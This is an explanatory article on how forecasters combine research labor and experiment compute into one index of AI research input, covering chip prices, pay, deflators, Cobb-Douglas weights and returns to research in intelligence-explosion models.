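# Combining research labor and experiment compute into one measure of AI research input

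## Why labor and compute are combined into one number

AI developers get better systems partly by training with more compute and partly by improving the software, meaning the algorithms and the data. Better software lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Software efficiency, written A, measures this improvement and doubles when the compute needed for a given capability halves.

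Raising A takes research, which has two main inputs. Research labor (L) is the thinking, coding and planning done by people and, increasingly, by AI systems. Experiment compute (K) is the computing power researchers use to test their ideas. A research input index (R) combines the two into one number. Forecasters use it to estimate how much software progress past research has produced, and to predict what happens if AI takes over the labor while the stock of chips stays roughly constant. These estimates depend heavily on how much weight each input gets, and nobody can observe the weights directly.

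### The two inputs in a real project

A language model learns from many kinds of text, such as web pages, code and academic papers, and its developers have to choose the proportions. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure they developed to choose them for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained many small models, each with 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and each on a different mixture. They then fitted a statistical model to the test scores and used it to find the mixture with the best predicted score. When they trained models with 1 billion parameters, their best mixture matched the final performance of unadjusted data, left in whatever proportions it happened to come, in about a third of the training steps. This is a gain in A, but the baseline was weak, so it doesn't mean that the field's software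 efficiency tripled.

The labor in such work is quite varied. According to the contributor list of *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a model project with several of the same people, Yanhong Li ran early proof-of-concept experiments and later evaluations. Pete Walsh worked on the training code and built the system that launches jobs on the cluster, and Ashish Sabharwal contributed to the theory. Others generated data or prepared the release.

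Most of the compute goes into repetition. Chen and colleagues found that the number of test runs has to grow in proportion to the number of data categories. Their default is three runs per category plus three more, so 64 categories require training 195 small models, and in principle a new set has to be trained whenever the data changes. They avoided much of this repetition by keeping the old proportions among categories that had not changed. Over five rounds of changes, this method needed 74% fewer runs and kept 95% of the benefit.

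So an idea replaced a good deal of compute, but only up to a point. When Chen and colleagues used test models of only 1 million parameters, the ranking of mixtures had a correlation of 0.73 with the ranking at 1 billion parameters, compared with more than 0.89 for test models of 15 million parameters and up. They judged the smallest models unreliable. When people choose an index, they disagree mainly about how far thinking can replace experiments.

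### Which compute counts

A laboratory's chips do several jobs, and only the first of these is experiment compute:

- testing research ideas (K);
- final training, the run that produces the released model;
- serving customers;
- running AI systems that do research labor themselves, such as coding agents. This is research inference compute (K_inf), and it belongs with the labor.

Final training stays out of K because it mostly applies what the researchers have already learned. It also uses less compute than people tend to assume. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that, across the whole Olmo 3 family, the final runs took 1.49 million chip-hours and development took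 6.85 million, or 82% of the total. The development chip-hours went to searches for good settings, tests of data mixtures, failed runs and ablations (runs that change or remove one ingredient to see whether it matters).

Companies show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. For scale, the research group Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for serving customers.

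Subtracting the final runs from the total gives something closer to an upper bound on K, since the remainder also includes generating synthetic training data and training models that are never released. Dollars are also a slightly misleading measure. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so a dollar spent on experiments buys less actual computation.

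The newer problem is K_inf, because a "research compute" figure for 2024 probably contains very little AI labor, but one for 2026 may contain a lot. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no public data on the size of that share.

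### Elasticities and growth rates

A production function converts quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Here, the function R = F(L, K) combines research labor L and experiment compute K into research input R. R has no natural unit, so only its changes, such as a doubling, are meaningful.

The running example throughout is a laboratory that spends $300 million a year on research, with $200 million (two thirds) going to experiment compute and $100 million (one third) to researchers' pay. Final training and serving customers come out of other budgets, and the laboratory doesn't yet use AI researchers. The split is rounded but plausible, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models.

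An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% rise in one input, with the others held fixed. If the laboratory's elasticities equal its budget shares, the compute weight, γ, is two thirds. Then 1% more compute with the same staff raises R by about 0.67%, and 1% more labor with the same compute raises it by about 0.33%. The assumption that elasticities equal budget shares needs a separate argument.

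Growth rates here are natural logarithms of the ratio of the new quantity to the old one. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's research and development compute spending was about $5 billion in 2024 and was projected to reach $9 billion in 2025. That is an 80% increase, or a log growth rate of ln(9/5) ≈ 0.59. A doubling is 0.69 and a tripling is 1.10. Log growth rates are convenient because they can be added across successive periods. Two doublings make a quadrupling, and ln 2 + ln 2 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39, whereas adding the two 100% increases gives 200% instead of the correct 300%.

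The same property turns the index into a weighted average. Writing g for a log growth rate per year:

g_R = (1 − γ)·g_L + γ·g_K

If the laboratory doubles its staff and quadruples its experiment compute in a year, g_R is a third of 0.69 plus two thirds of 1.39, or about 1.16. Research input has slightly more than tripled. (Keeping γ fixed through changes this large is the Cobb-Douglas assumption, which multiplies the inputs together, each raised to a fixed power.)

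### From research input to software progress

Most of this literature borrows an equation from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = θ·A^(1−β)·R^λ

The left side is the speed at which software efficiency improves, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ governs how much faster progress goes when more research happens at the same time. A value below 1 means that doubling the effort less than doubles the speed, because researchers duplicate one another's work and some steps have to wait for others. The exponent β covers ideas getting harder to find. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of A:

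g_A = θ·A^(−β)·R^λ

When β is above zero, the same research input produces slower proportional growth as A rises. If λ and β are both 1, each doubling of A halves the growth rate unless R also doubles.

The ratio λ/β, written r, is the returns to research. One can measure it without knowing λ or β separately, provided progress is steady:

- Steady progress means that g_A stays constant from year to year.
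- A itself keeps rising, so the term A^(−β) keeps shrinking, at the rate β·g_A.
- For g_A to hold constant, R^λ has to grow just fast enough to make up for this, and it grows at the rate λ·g_R.
- Hence β·g_A = λ·g_R, and r = λ/β = g_A/g_R.

The shortcut is to estimate r as the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research input. This ratio is below the true r if progress was speeding up over the period, and above it if progress was slowing down. Cunningham and colleagues consider the historical record smooth enough for the shortcut, but they don't expect it to work if AI starts to accelerate its own development.

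Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Under steady growth, using current research instead gives the same r, because both grow at the same rate. In the report's toy example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can now run two such researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that 18, the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. Each doubling then needs three times as much research as the last, so r ≈ 0.63. If the second doubling takes only 3 papers, it lasts 1.5 months, and progress speeds up for as long as each doubling needs one and a half times as much research as the last, which gives r ≈ 1.7. Progress speeds up when r is above 1 and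 slows down when it is below 1.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) derives the same line from the Jones equation and cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI. These estimates would point to acceleration if research input grew in step with A, as the derivation assumes. That assumption is reasonable for labor, since more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. It is much less obvious for experiments on a fixed stock of chips, and Chan and colleagues set compute limits aside in that calculation for simplicity. The estimates are also based on counts of people who published papers and include no measure of compute.

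### Looking back and looking ahead

The backward-looking use of the index is to estimate r from past growth, with the index's growth rate as the denominator. For example, say the laboratory described earlier tripled its software efficiency in the year when it doubled its staff and quadrupled its experiment compute, and that this pace is typical. Software efficiency grew by 1.10 in log terms and the weighted index grew by 1.16, so r is 0.95. Counting only researchers reduces the denominator to 0.69 and raises r to 1.58. The same history therefore gives estimates on opposite sides of 1, depending on whether the measure of input includes compute.

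The forward-looking use starts from a change in the inputs, such as AI raising the laboratory's research labor tenfold while experiment compute stays constant. R then rises tenfold in a labor-only index, but only by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, in the weighted index.

A forecast needs both halves. In the Jones equation, a lasting increase in R eventually lifts A above the path it would otherwise have followed by the same factor raised to the power r. (This leaves out any further feedback from better software to more labor.) For the laboratory:

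| Index for measuring r | Index for the tenfold rise in labor | Eventual gain in A |
|---|---|---|
| Labor only | Labor only | about 38 times |
| Weighted | Weighted | about 2.1 times |
| Weighted | Labor only | about 8.9 times |

The last row is a mistake. It measures research input as labor and compute when explaining the past, but as labor alone when predicting the future. The mistake is easy to make when r comes from one paper and the forecast of AI labor from another. The index must also have the same scale for the past and the future. If someone squared R, its past growth rate would double and r would halve, so the forecast would be right only if the future rise in R were squared too.

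The first row is consistent but probably far too high, because it attributes progress to the researchers that the extra compute helped produce. Chan and colleagues warn that estimates from a period of rapid growth in compute may overstate r for this reason. They also note that r is lower when only labor increases than when all inputs do. In the running example, the response to labor alone is a third of 0.95, or about 0.32, while dividing by the growth in staff gives 1.58. People could describe either figure as the returns to research labor.

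Past data may not be enough to determine the weights. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, labor and experiment compute both triple each year. Any weighted average of two equal growth rates is that same rate, so R triples whatever γ is. A also triples in their figures, so r is 1 regardless of the weights. The weights do affect the forecast, where ten times the labor raises R about 2.15 times if γ is two thirds and about 4.6 times if γ is one third. When the two inputs have grown together, evidence on the weights has to come from something other than their growth rates. Both Cunningham and colleagues and Chan and colleagues ask AI companies to disclose how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers.

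## Units and prices for experiment compute and labor

If AI companies published how they divide their research spending, the figures would be in dollars, but the index combines quantities. To convert dollars into quantities, a forecaster has to pick a unit for each input and find its price. Counting chips in thousands instead of singly doesn't change growth rates, though it does change the weights in a CES aggregate. The unit does have to mean the same thing in both years being compared, which is often not the case for AI hardware.

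### Units for compute

The most direct unit of compute is the operation, a single addition or multiplication. Laboratories rarely publish how many operations they perform, so outsiders estimate the total from the number of chips and how long they run. In an example from Epoch AI, 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, perform on the order of 10^24 operations in two months. This assumes 30% utilization, meaning the chips average 30% of their peak speed. If engineers raise utilization to 40%, the same chips do a third more work in the same time, but an estimate that still assumes 30% does not include the increase.

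Operations also differ in numerical precision. Chips can work with 16-, 8- or 4-bit numbers, and they run faster with fewer bits. IFP, a think tank in Washington, rates Nvidia's Blackwell generation as substantially more powerful than the H100's generation at 4 bits. A plain count of operations would include all the extra speed. For its data on chip prices, Epoch AI instead multiplies each chip's peak operations by the number of bits, so doubling the speed at half the precision leaves the total unchanged. Neither convention is always right. If an experiment gives the same answer at 4 bits as at 8, researchers who switch can run about twice as many experiments, a gain that Epoch's measure would not count.

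Chip-hours are easier to observe, because they appear on bills and in technical reports. They work well for comparing two projects on the same chip, but badly over several years, because chips get faster. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading machine of 2030 will perform 2 × 10^22 operations per second with two million chips, which is 10^16 per chip, or ten times the H100's speed. A laboratory could use the same number of chip-hours in 2030 as today and have ten times the experiment compute.

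Epoch AI accounts for differences in chip performance by measuring compute in H100-equivalents, which are calculated by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes estimates, in the same unit, of how much compute leading developers use for research, training and inference. This can differ a lot from how much they own.

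The main thing H100-equivalents leave out is memory. Epoch AI's price data use the H100's specifications for the later H200, so the two chips count the same. But according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory to the H100's 80 and moves data 43% faster. These differences matter most for generating text, when a chip often spends more time fetching the model's parameters from memory than calculating with them. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6 times. H100-equivalents therefore probably understate the growth of research inference compute. They may understate experiment compute too, since many experiments now involve models generating long answers during training.

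The remaining option is deflated dollars, meaning spending divided by a price index for compute. Often this is the only measure available, because the company discloses only its budget. The result is in whatever unit the price refers to, so it has the same faults as that unit. For example, dividing spending by the price of an H100-hour gives a number of H100-hours.

### Units for labor

Headcount is the usual measure of labor. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) took the headcounts of four AI companies from PitchBook, a database of private companies. PitchBook doesn't separate researchers and engineers from sales or operations staff, so they had to assume that the ratio between the two groups stayed constant. That is doubtful for companies that started selling popular products during the study period. If these companies hired sales and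 support staff faster than researchers, total headcount exaggerates the growth of research labor.

Counting hours worked would capture longer working weeks, but AI companies don't publish hours. Weighting staff by pay is a more promising correction. Suppose the running example's $100 million for labor pays 80 engineers at $500,000 each and 20 senior researchers at $3 million each. Hiring 20 more people at these rates raises headcount by 20%, but it raises pay-weighted labor by 10% if they are engineers and 60% if they are senior researchers. Weighting by pay improves the measure if pay follows what people contribute, but less so when companies are bidding against each other for a few famous researchers. Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories for staff numbers by seniority and role, which would let others treat the groups as separate inputs.

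### The rental price of a chip-hour

The simplest price for compute is what a cloud company charges to rent a chip for an hour. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, gets these prices from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers and checks them against actual transactions.

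Advertised prices are easier to find than transaction prices, but they are a poor guide to actual prices. SemiAnalysis explains that providers of on-demand chips usually hold their price fixed and let the share of rented chips vary, so the advertised price stays flat for months and then jumps. It can also be well above what most customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the mid-October transaction price of $2.74 with a median advertised price of $3.53. The running example's $200 million would buy 73 million chip-hours at the transaction price and 57 million at the advertised price. If the ratio between the two prices stays constant, either one gives the same growth rate. But a forecaster who used advertised prices for one year and transaction prices for the next would calculate a 29% increase in compute even if spending and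 both prices had not changed.

Prices of different chips don't always move together. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) covers two Nvidia chips of the same generation during one week of November. An index that combines such prices has to keep changes in the mix of chips or sellers from showing up as changes in price. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes one attempt to do this. It uses a separate index for each of three chips and averages spot and contract prices with weights meant to limit this distortion.

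### The user cost of an owned chip

Large laboratories also buy chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, developers can rent until they need around $30 million of compute, tend to buy chips from there up to about $1 billion, and need new data centers beyond that. A purchase pays for several years of computing, so counting the whole price in the first year would put the research input in the wrong place. Economists spread it out with a user cost, the cost of having the chip available for one hour:

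c = P·(i + δ)/h + e

- P is the purchase price, including the chip's share of the server.
- i is the yearly return that lenders and investors require.
- δ is the fraction of its value that the chip loses in a year.
- h is the number of hours of use in the year.
- e is the cost of power per hour.

For a current example, GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) gives a price of $200,000 to $320,000 for a server with eight H100s. This is a rough figure from a company that rents out chips and would like buying to look expensive. Near the middle of the range, a chip with its share of the server costs $32,000. With the chip in use all year, or 8,760 hours, the costs are:

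- **Depreciation:** Over a six-year life, the chip loses a sixth of its price each year, or $0.61 an hour.
- **Financing:** SemiAnalysis reports that long rental deals usually earn a yearly return in the teens. At 15%, the first year's financing costs $0.55 an hour.
- **Power:** SemiAnalysis' figures for large clusters imply about 2 kilowatts per GB300, which is generous for an H100. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, this adds $0.20.

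The total is $1.36 an hour, about half the October transaction price. Part of the gap comes from omitted costs, such as buildings, staff and the network between servers. Idle time also raises the cost per useful hour, to $1.74 if the chip is unused for a quarter of the year.

Depreciation is the least certain number. A three-year life would raise the total to $1.97. SemiAnalysis recalls that financial analysts used to criticize cloud companies for assuming a six-year life, because the analysts expected newer chips to make old ones nearly worthless. Demand then rose so much that some customers renewed their H100 contracts at the price they had agreed to two or three years earlier. So chips may recently have lost value more slowly than even the six-year assumption implies, although another good generation of chips could reverse that.

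Whitfill and Wu used rental rates for every company in their data, including those that owned chips, reasoning that competition should bring rents into line with the cost of owning. They acknowledged that Nvidia's dominance makes the chip market uncompetitive, but cited research in which rental rates and ownership costs gave fairly similar prices. Their data stop in 2024, before the shortage. In a shortage, rents can rise well above the cost of chips that a laboratory bought earlier, so the choice of method matters more now.

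### Markups, contracts and internal prices

A laboratory that buys chips from Nvidia pays Nvidia's profit margin as part of the price. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and Epoch AI values these at roughly what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. By that measure, Google's TPU v6e delivers 5.9 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 and about 2.5 times as much as the GB300. Epoch AI warns that an outside buyer would probably pay more for Google's and Amazon's chips. Using a chip costs Google the income it could have earned by renting that chip to someone else, so a forecaster who priced Google's experiments from its manufacturing payments would underestimate its compute costs and compute's share of its research spending.

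Markups also change over time. SemiAnalysis reports that when memory became scarce in early 2026, server manufacturers raised their prices by significantly more than their costs had risen. A price index has to include increases like this, or the extra spending will be counted as extra compute.

The price a laboratory pays under a long contract can differ from the current price. AI laboratories dominate the market for four- and five-year deals, according to SemiAnalysis, while the one-year price mostly reflects smaller customers and spillover from large ones. If the running example's laboratory signed a one-year contract in October 2025 at $1.70 an hour, its $200 million bought 118 million chip-hours. Dividing that spending by the March price of $2.35 would give only 85 million. A forecaster therefore needs the contract price to convert past spending into chip-hours. But to work out whether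 the laboratory would rather have another researcher or more compute, the forecaster needs the current price of another chip-hour, which by March was $2.35.

In some cases neither price is right. A chip that runs an experiment can't serve paying customers at the same time, so its internal price is at least what it would have earned from them, minus the other costs of serving them. When chips are easy to rent, the internal price shouldn't stay far above the market price, because the company can rent more chips and do both. But SemiAnalysis reported in spring 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. When capacity is that scarce, an experiment can cost the company much more than the rent. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models process and companies bill for,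 is growing much faster than supply, which would push internal prices higher.

The value of an hour of chip time is hard to infer from token prices, because what a chip earns also depends on how many tokens it can produce in an hour, and better software and hardware keep raising that number. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices fell steeply in 2026 while the cost of renting chips rose. He attributes the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. If a laboratory with spare chips would earn less from serving customers than the chips rent for, it does better to sublet them, as some renters already do.

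The price of research labor done by AI can also differ from its cost. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* values OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents at the prices outside customers pay. Those prices are a fair measure of OpenAI's cost if the researchers' use displaced paying customers. If the agents ran on chips that would otherwise have been idle, the cost to OpenAI was little more than the electricity.

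### Salary and equity

AI companies pay their researchers partly in shares, whose value is harder to find than a salary. For some years, Whitfill and Wu could divide the total staff costs in DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements by headcount. For the other years, they collected salaries from job advertisements and pay websites and assumed that salary made up 40% of total pay, so a researcher with a $400,000 salary would cost $1 million.

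They point out that the exact percentage doesn't affect their results as long as it stays constant, but it may have changed. If competition for researchers raises each researcher's total pay from $1 million to $1.5 million entirely through shares, a wage series based on salaries shows no increase. The laboratory's spending on the same 100 people rises from $100 million to $150 million, and a forecaster who relies on the salary series will conclude that it hired 50 more people.

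The percentage also affects the weights. Without equity, the running example's labor bill would be $40 million instead of $100 million, and labor's share of research spending would fall from a third to a sixth.

Even complete pay data don't separate the price of labor from its quality. If a laboratory's average pay rises by half, the price of labor may have risen, meaning the laboratory pays more for the same work, or it may have hired better researchers. Telling these apart would require tracking pay for the same job at the same level of experience, but few jobs at the top of this market are comparable.

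### From spending to real input

Given prices for both inputs, a forecaster can get the growth of research input from the budget alone. Cunningham and colleagues derive the relationship for any number of inputs. With two, write w for the pay of one unit of labor and p for the price of one unit of compute. Total spending X is then

X = w·L + p·K

Let s_L and s_K be the shares of spending that go to labor and compute. Growth in total spending is the average of the growth in each part, weighted by these shares. Spending on labor grows at the rate of pay plus the rate of staff, and spending on compute works the same way:

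g_X = s_L·(g_w + g_L) + s_K·(g_p + g_K)

Collecting the prices and the quantities separately gives

g_X = (s_L·g_w + s_K·g_p) + (s_L·g_L + s_K·g_K)

The first bracket is the growth of an index of input prices. The second is the growth of real input, which equals g_R if spending shares are the right weights. So:

growth in real input = growth in spending − growth in input prices

This is exact at each instant. It is also exact over a whole year if the shares stay constant, as in the following example.

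Suppose the laboratory triples its budget from $300 million to $900 million and still spends two thirds of it on compute. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar of AI chips, before adjusting for inflation, grew by 45% a year from 2023 to 2025. If the price of using compute changes in inverse proportion, it falls by 31% a year, a log growth rate of −0.37. Also suppose that pay for the same work rises by 20%, a log growth rate of 0.18.

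- Spending grows by ln 3, or 1.10.
- Input prices grow by two thirds of −0.37 plus a third of 0.18, or about −0.19.
- Real input grows by 1.10 + 0.19, or 1.29, which means it rises to 3.62 times its old level.

The quantities confirm this. Compute rises 4.35 times and labor 2.5 times, and their weighted average in log terms is again 1.29.

Deflating everything by wages is a tempting shortcut, since it is a traditional way of measuring research effort when most of the cost is people. Here it gives 3/1.2, or 2.5 times. That is correct for labor, but it treats the compute budget as though it had bought researchers. The error carries over to the returns to research, r. If software efficiency tripled in the same year and this pace is typical, r is 1.10 divided by the growth in real input:

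| Deflator | Rise in real input | Estimated r |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.00 times | 1.00 |
| Consumer prices (up 3%) | 2.91 times | 1.03 |
| Wages for everything | 2.50 times | 1.20 |
| Compute price for everything | 4.35 times | 0.75 |
| Each input by its own price | 3.62 times | 0.85 |

The wage deflator moves r from 0.85 to 1.20, across the line between slowing and accelerating progress.

Whether deflating by wages overstates or understates the growth in real input depends on how compute prices change. A laboratory that rented H100s on one-year contracts would have paid 38% more per hour in March 2026 than in October 2025. If compute prices rise by that much instead of falling by 31%, the same tripled budget buys only 2.27 times the real input, and deflating by wages slightly overstates the growth.

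Even the falling trend in Epoch AI's data is uneven. Performance per dollar, adjusted for inflation, improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips. A constant annual rate of 45% could therefore be badly wrong for any single year. That rate also describes the newest purchases, while a laboratory's experiments run partly on older chips.

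Cunningham and colleagues conclude that no existing deflator fits AI research, because compute prices fall rapidly and wages do not. Rising compute rents in 2026 weaken that reason, but the conclusion still holds because compute prices and wages still move differently. Token prices can't replace an index of compute prices, because they reflect better software as well as cheaper computing. Both contribute to the 13-fold yearly fall since 2023 that Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, finds in the cost of a given level of AI performance. Cunningham and colleagues would like laboratories to publish their total research spending along with their own deflator. Laboratories know their own contracts, chips and pay grades, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

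## Cobb-Douglas weights and what they assume

Once a forecaster has a quantity for each input, the simplest way to combine them is to raise each to a fixed power and multiply the results:

R = K^γ · L^(1−γ)

The function is named after Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas, who in 1928 fitted it to data on American manufacturing. In the running example, γ is two thirds, so doubling experiment compute multiplies research input by 2^(2/3), about 1.59, and doubling labor multiplies it by 2^(1/3), about 1.26. Doubling both multiplies it by the product of these two factors, which is 2.

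### What fixed exponents imply

Each exponent is an elasticity, so with an exponent of 2/3, 1% more compute raises R by about 0.67% (1.01^(2/3) ≈ 1.0067). This percentage is the same at any starting point, which is a strong assumption. It implies that doubling compute would raise R by 59% both in a laboratory where researchers queue for chips and in one where half the chips sit idle.

Changing the unit of an input rescales the index but doesn't change γ, as long as the old and new measures differ by a constant factor. Counting compute in thousands of chip-hours makes R 1,000^(2/3), or 100, times smaller in every year. Headcount and working speed are both measures of labor, but they may not differ by a constant factor. If doubling the staff is worth only as much as having the existing staff work 1.41 times faster, the equivalent speed grows as the square root of headcount, so the exponent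 on headcount has to be half the exponent on speed.

Fixed exponents also keep spending shares constant when prices move, provided the laboratory gets as much research as it can from its budget. With compute at price p and labor at price w:

- One more dollar of compute buys 1/p units, and each unit adds γ·R/K, so the dollar adds γ·R/(p·K).
- One more dollar of labor adds (1 − γ)·R/(w·L).
- If these differed, the laboratory could gain by moving a dollar from one input to the other. At the best split they are equal, so p·K/(w·L) = γ/(1 − γ).

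The right side contains no prices. Compute therefore gets the share γ of the budget whatever a chip-hour costs.

Suppose the price of compute halves while the running example's budget stays at $300 million. If the laboratory keeps spending $200 million on compute, it gets twice as much, and R rises 1.59 times. If it moves $50 million from compute to researchers, both inputs end up 1.5 times their old level and so does R. Moving $50 million the other way gives 2.5 times the compute and half the labor, and R rises only 1.46 times. So if laboratories' spending shares drift as compute gets cheaper, either the exponents are not fixed or the laboratories are not choosing the best split. (Forecasters who read the weights off spending have to assume that they are.)

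Finally, Cobb-Douglas sets no upper limit on research input when one input is fixed. In the running example, with compute held constant, R rises as the cube root of labor, so a tenfold rise in R takes 1,000 times the labor and a hundredfold rise takes a million times. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives the maximum speed of software progress with compute fixed and labor growing without limit, assuming equal weights of 0.5. The maximum is infinite under Cobb-Douglas, but 102 times today's speed if the two inputs are even slightly complementary, with a substitution parameter ρ of −0.15.

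### Exponents that do not sum to one

Some forecasters use exponents that sum to less than one, so that doubling both inputs less than doubles R. With exponent a on compute, b on labor and s for their sum,

K^a · L^b = (K^(a/s) · L^(b/s))^s

The weights inside the brackets sum to one again, and s is now an exponent on the whole aggregate. There it has the same effect as λ, the parallelization penalty in the Jones equation. Ord (2026) calls this penalty the stepping-on-toes effect in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Cunningham and colleagues use weights that sum to one and argue that this loses no generality. R has no natural scale, so any diminishing returns can go into the exponent outside it.

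The penalty can also go inside the aggregate, on labor alone. This suits the view that people get in one another's way but experiments don't. With a penalty of 0.5 and γ at two thirds, the possibilities are:

| Place of the penalty | Exponent on compute | Exponent on labor | Effect of 10 times the compute | Effect of 10 times the labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.33 | 4.6 times | 2.2 times |
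| On the whole aggregate | 0.33 | 0.17 | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| On labor only | 0.67 | 0.17 | 4.6 times | 1.5 times |

Penalizing labor alone for crowding cuts its share of the exponents from a third to a fifth, whereas penalizing the whole aggregate leaves it at a third. Taking γ from one source and λ from another is therefore risky. If the labor weight already includes a crowding penalty and the forecaster applies another to the whole aggregate, the exponent on labor falls to 0.08, and ten times the labor raises research input by only 21%.

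### Weights from thought experiments

One way to get the exponents is to ask researchers what would happen if one input changed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made a guess of this kind, partly from the answers to some poll questions. Greenblatt guessed that researchers with ten times less compute would work about 2.5 times slower, after they had adapted to having less. With labor fixed, R is proportional to K^γ, so

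(1/10)^γ = 1/2.5, and γ = log10(2.5) ≈ 0.40

Labor gets the other 0.60. That figure comes from assuming that the weights sum to one, since the question was only about compute.

γ is quite sensitive to the guess. If researchers would work half as fast, γ is 0.30, and if they would work a third as fast, it is 0.48. The words "after adapting" also matter, because a team that lost 90% of its chips tomorrow would have to stop most of its experiments, but over a year it could switch to projects that need fewer chips. A question about next week would therefore probably give a larger γ than one about next year.

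Asking researchers how much compute cuts of several sizes would slow them down can show whether Cobb-Douglas is the right form, but asking about only one cut can't. If γ is 0.40 at every level of compute, halving compute should make researchers 1.3 times slower, and cutting it a hundredfold should make them 6.3 times slower. If a researcher answers 2.5 for a tenfold cut and 20 for a hundredfold cut, those answers don't fit a constant exponent.

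Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it would be better to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. They offer this as a cheap substitute for an experiment that gives teams random amounts of labor and compute. Suppose a manager answers 1.5 times for researchers and 1.2 times for compute. The exponents are log2(1.5), or 0.58, and log2(1.2), or 0.26, so labor has 69% of the total weight. Under Cobb-Douglas, the manager's answer for doubling both should be 1.5 × 1.2, or 1.8. A higher answer, such as 1.95, would suggest that labor and compute are complements, and a lower one would suggest that they are substitutes. An overall parallelization penalty doesn't bias this test, because it affects the product and the combined answer equally.

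Greenblatt later moved to a split of 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. This split comes from an appendix to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which responds to a productivity figure that Anthropic published for its model Mythos Preview. The split is Greenblatt's judgment, not the result of a new survey, and is meant for cases where neither input changes by more than about 30 times. Greenblatt also considers splits of 0.7/0.3 and 0.3/0.7 somewhat plausible.

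Labor in this split means serial speed. Quadrupling labor is equivalent to everyone at the company doing everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster without any help from AI. This definition gives a reason for the weights to sum to one. If all employees work X times faster and the company has X times the experiment compute, research should go X times faster, at least until ideas get harder to find. (Greenblatt notes that more chips are not quite as good as faster chips, but doesn't expect this to matter much.) The same reasoning fails for headcount, because four times as many people can't do a sequence of dependent steps four times faster.

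In July 2026, Kwa used the same split to estimate how much researcher uplift would double the speed of AI research and development with compute held constant. The result was 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5 times. The other splits in Redwood's appendix give 2.7 times if labor's exponent is 0.7 and 10 times if it is 0.3, so a company's estimate of whether it is near a doubling depends heavily on which split it uses.

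### A forecast in which the weight matters little

There are also forecasts in which labor's share makes little difference. Thomas Kwa built one in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model on which Kwa based it. With A for software efficiency and K for compute, its central equation is

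dA/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · K^ζ · A^(1−β)

Here L is human labor and f is the fraction of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those tasks gets L/(1 − f). If AI does half the tasks, people have twice as much time for each of the others. Kwa assumes that AI always finishes its own tasks faster than people finish theirs, so the quantity of AI labor never limits research. The model uses a single compute series that doesn't separate experiments from training or from running AI researchers.

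Labor's share of the exponents, α/(α + ζ), ranges from 0.12 to 0.35, and the sum α + ζ ranges from 0.8 to 1. Kwa describes the parameters as basically educated guesses, taken from other forecasting models and from asking around. The simulations draw each parameter at random from its range. In the median simulation, AI can do 99% of AI research and development in 2032.

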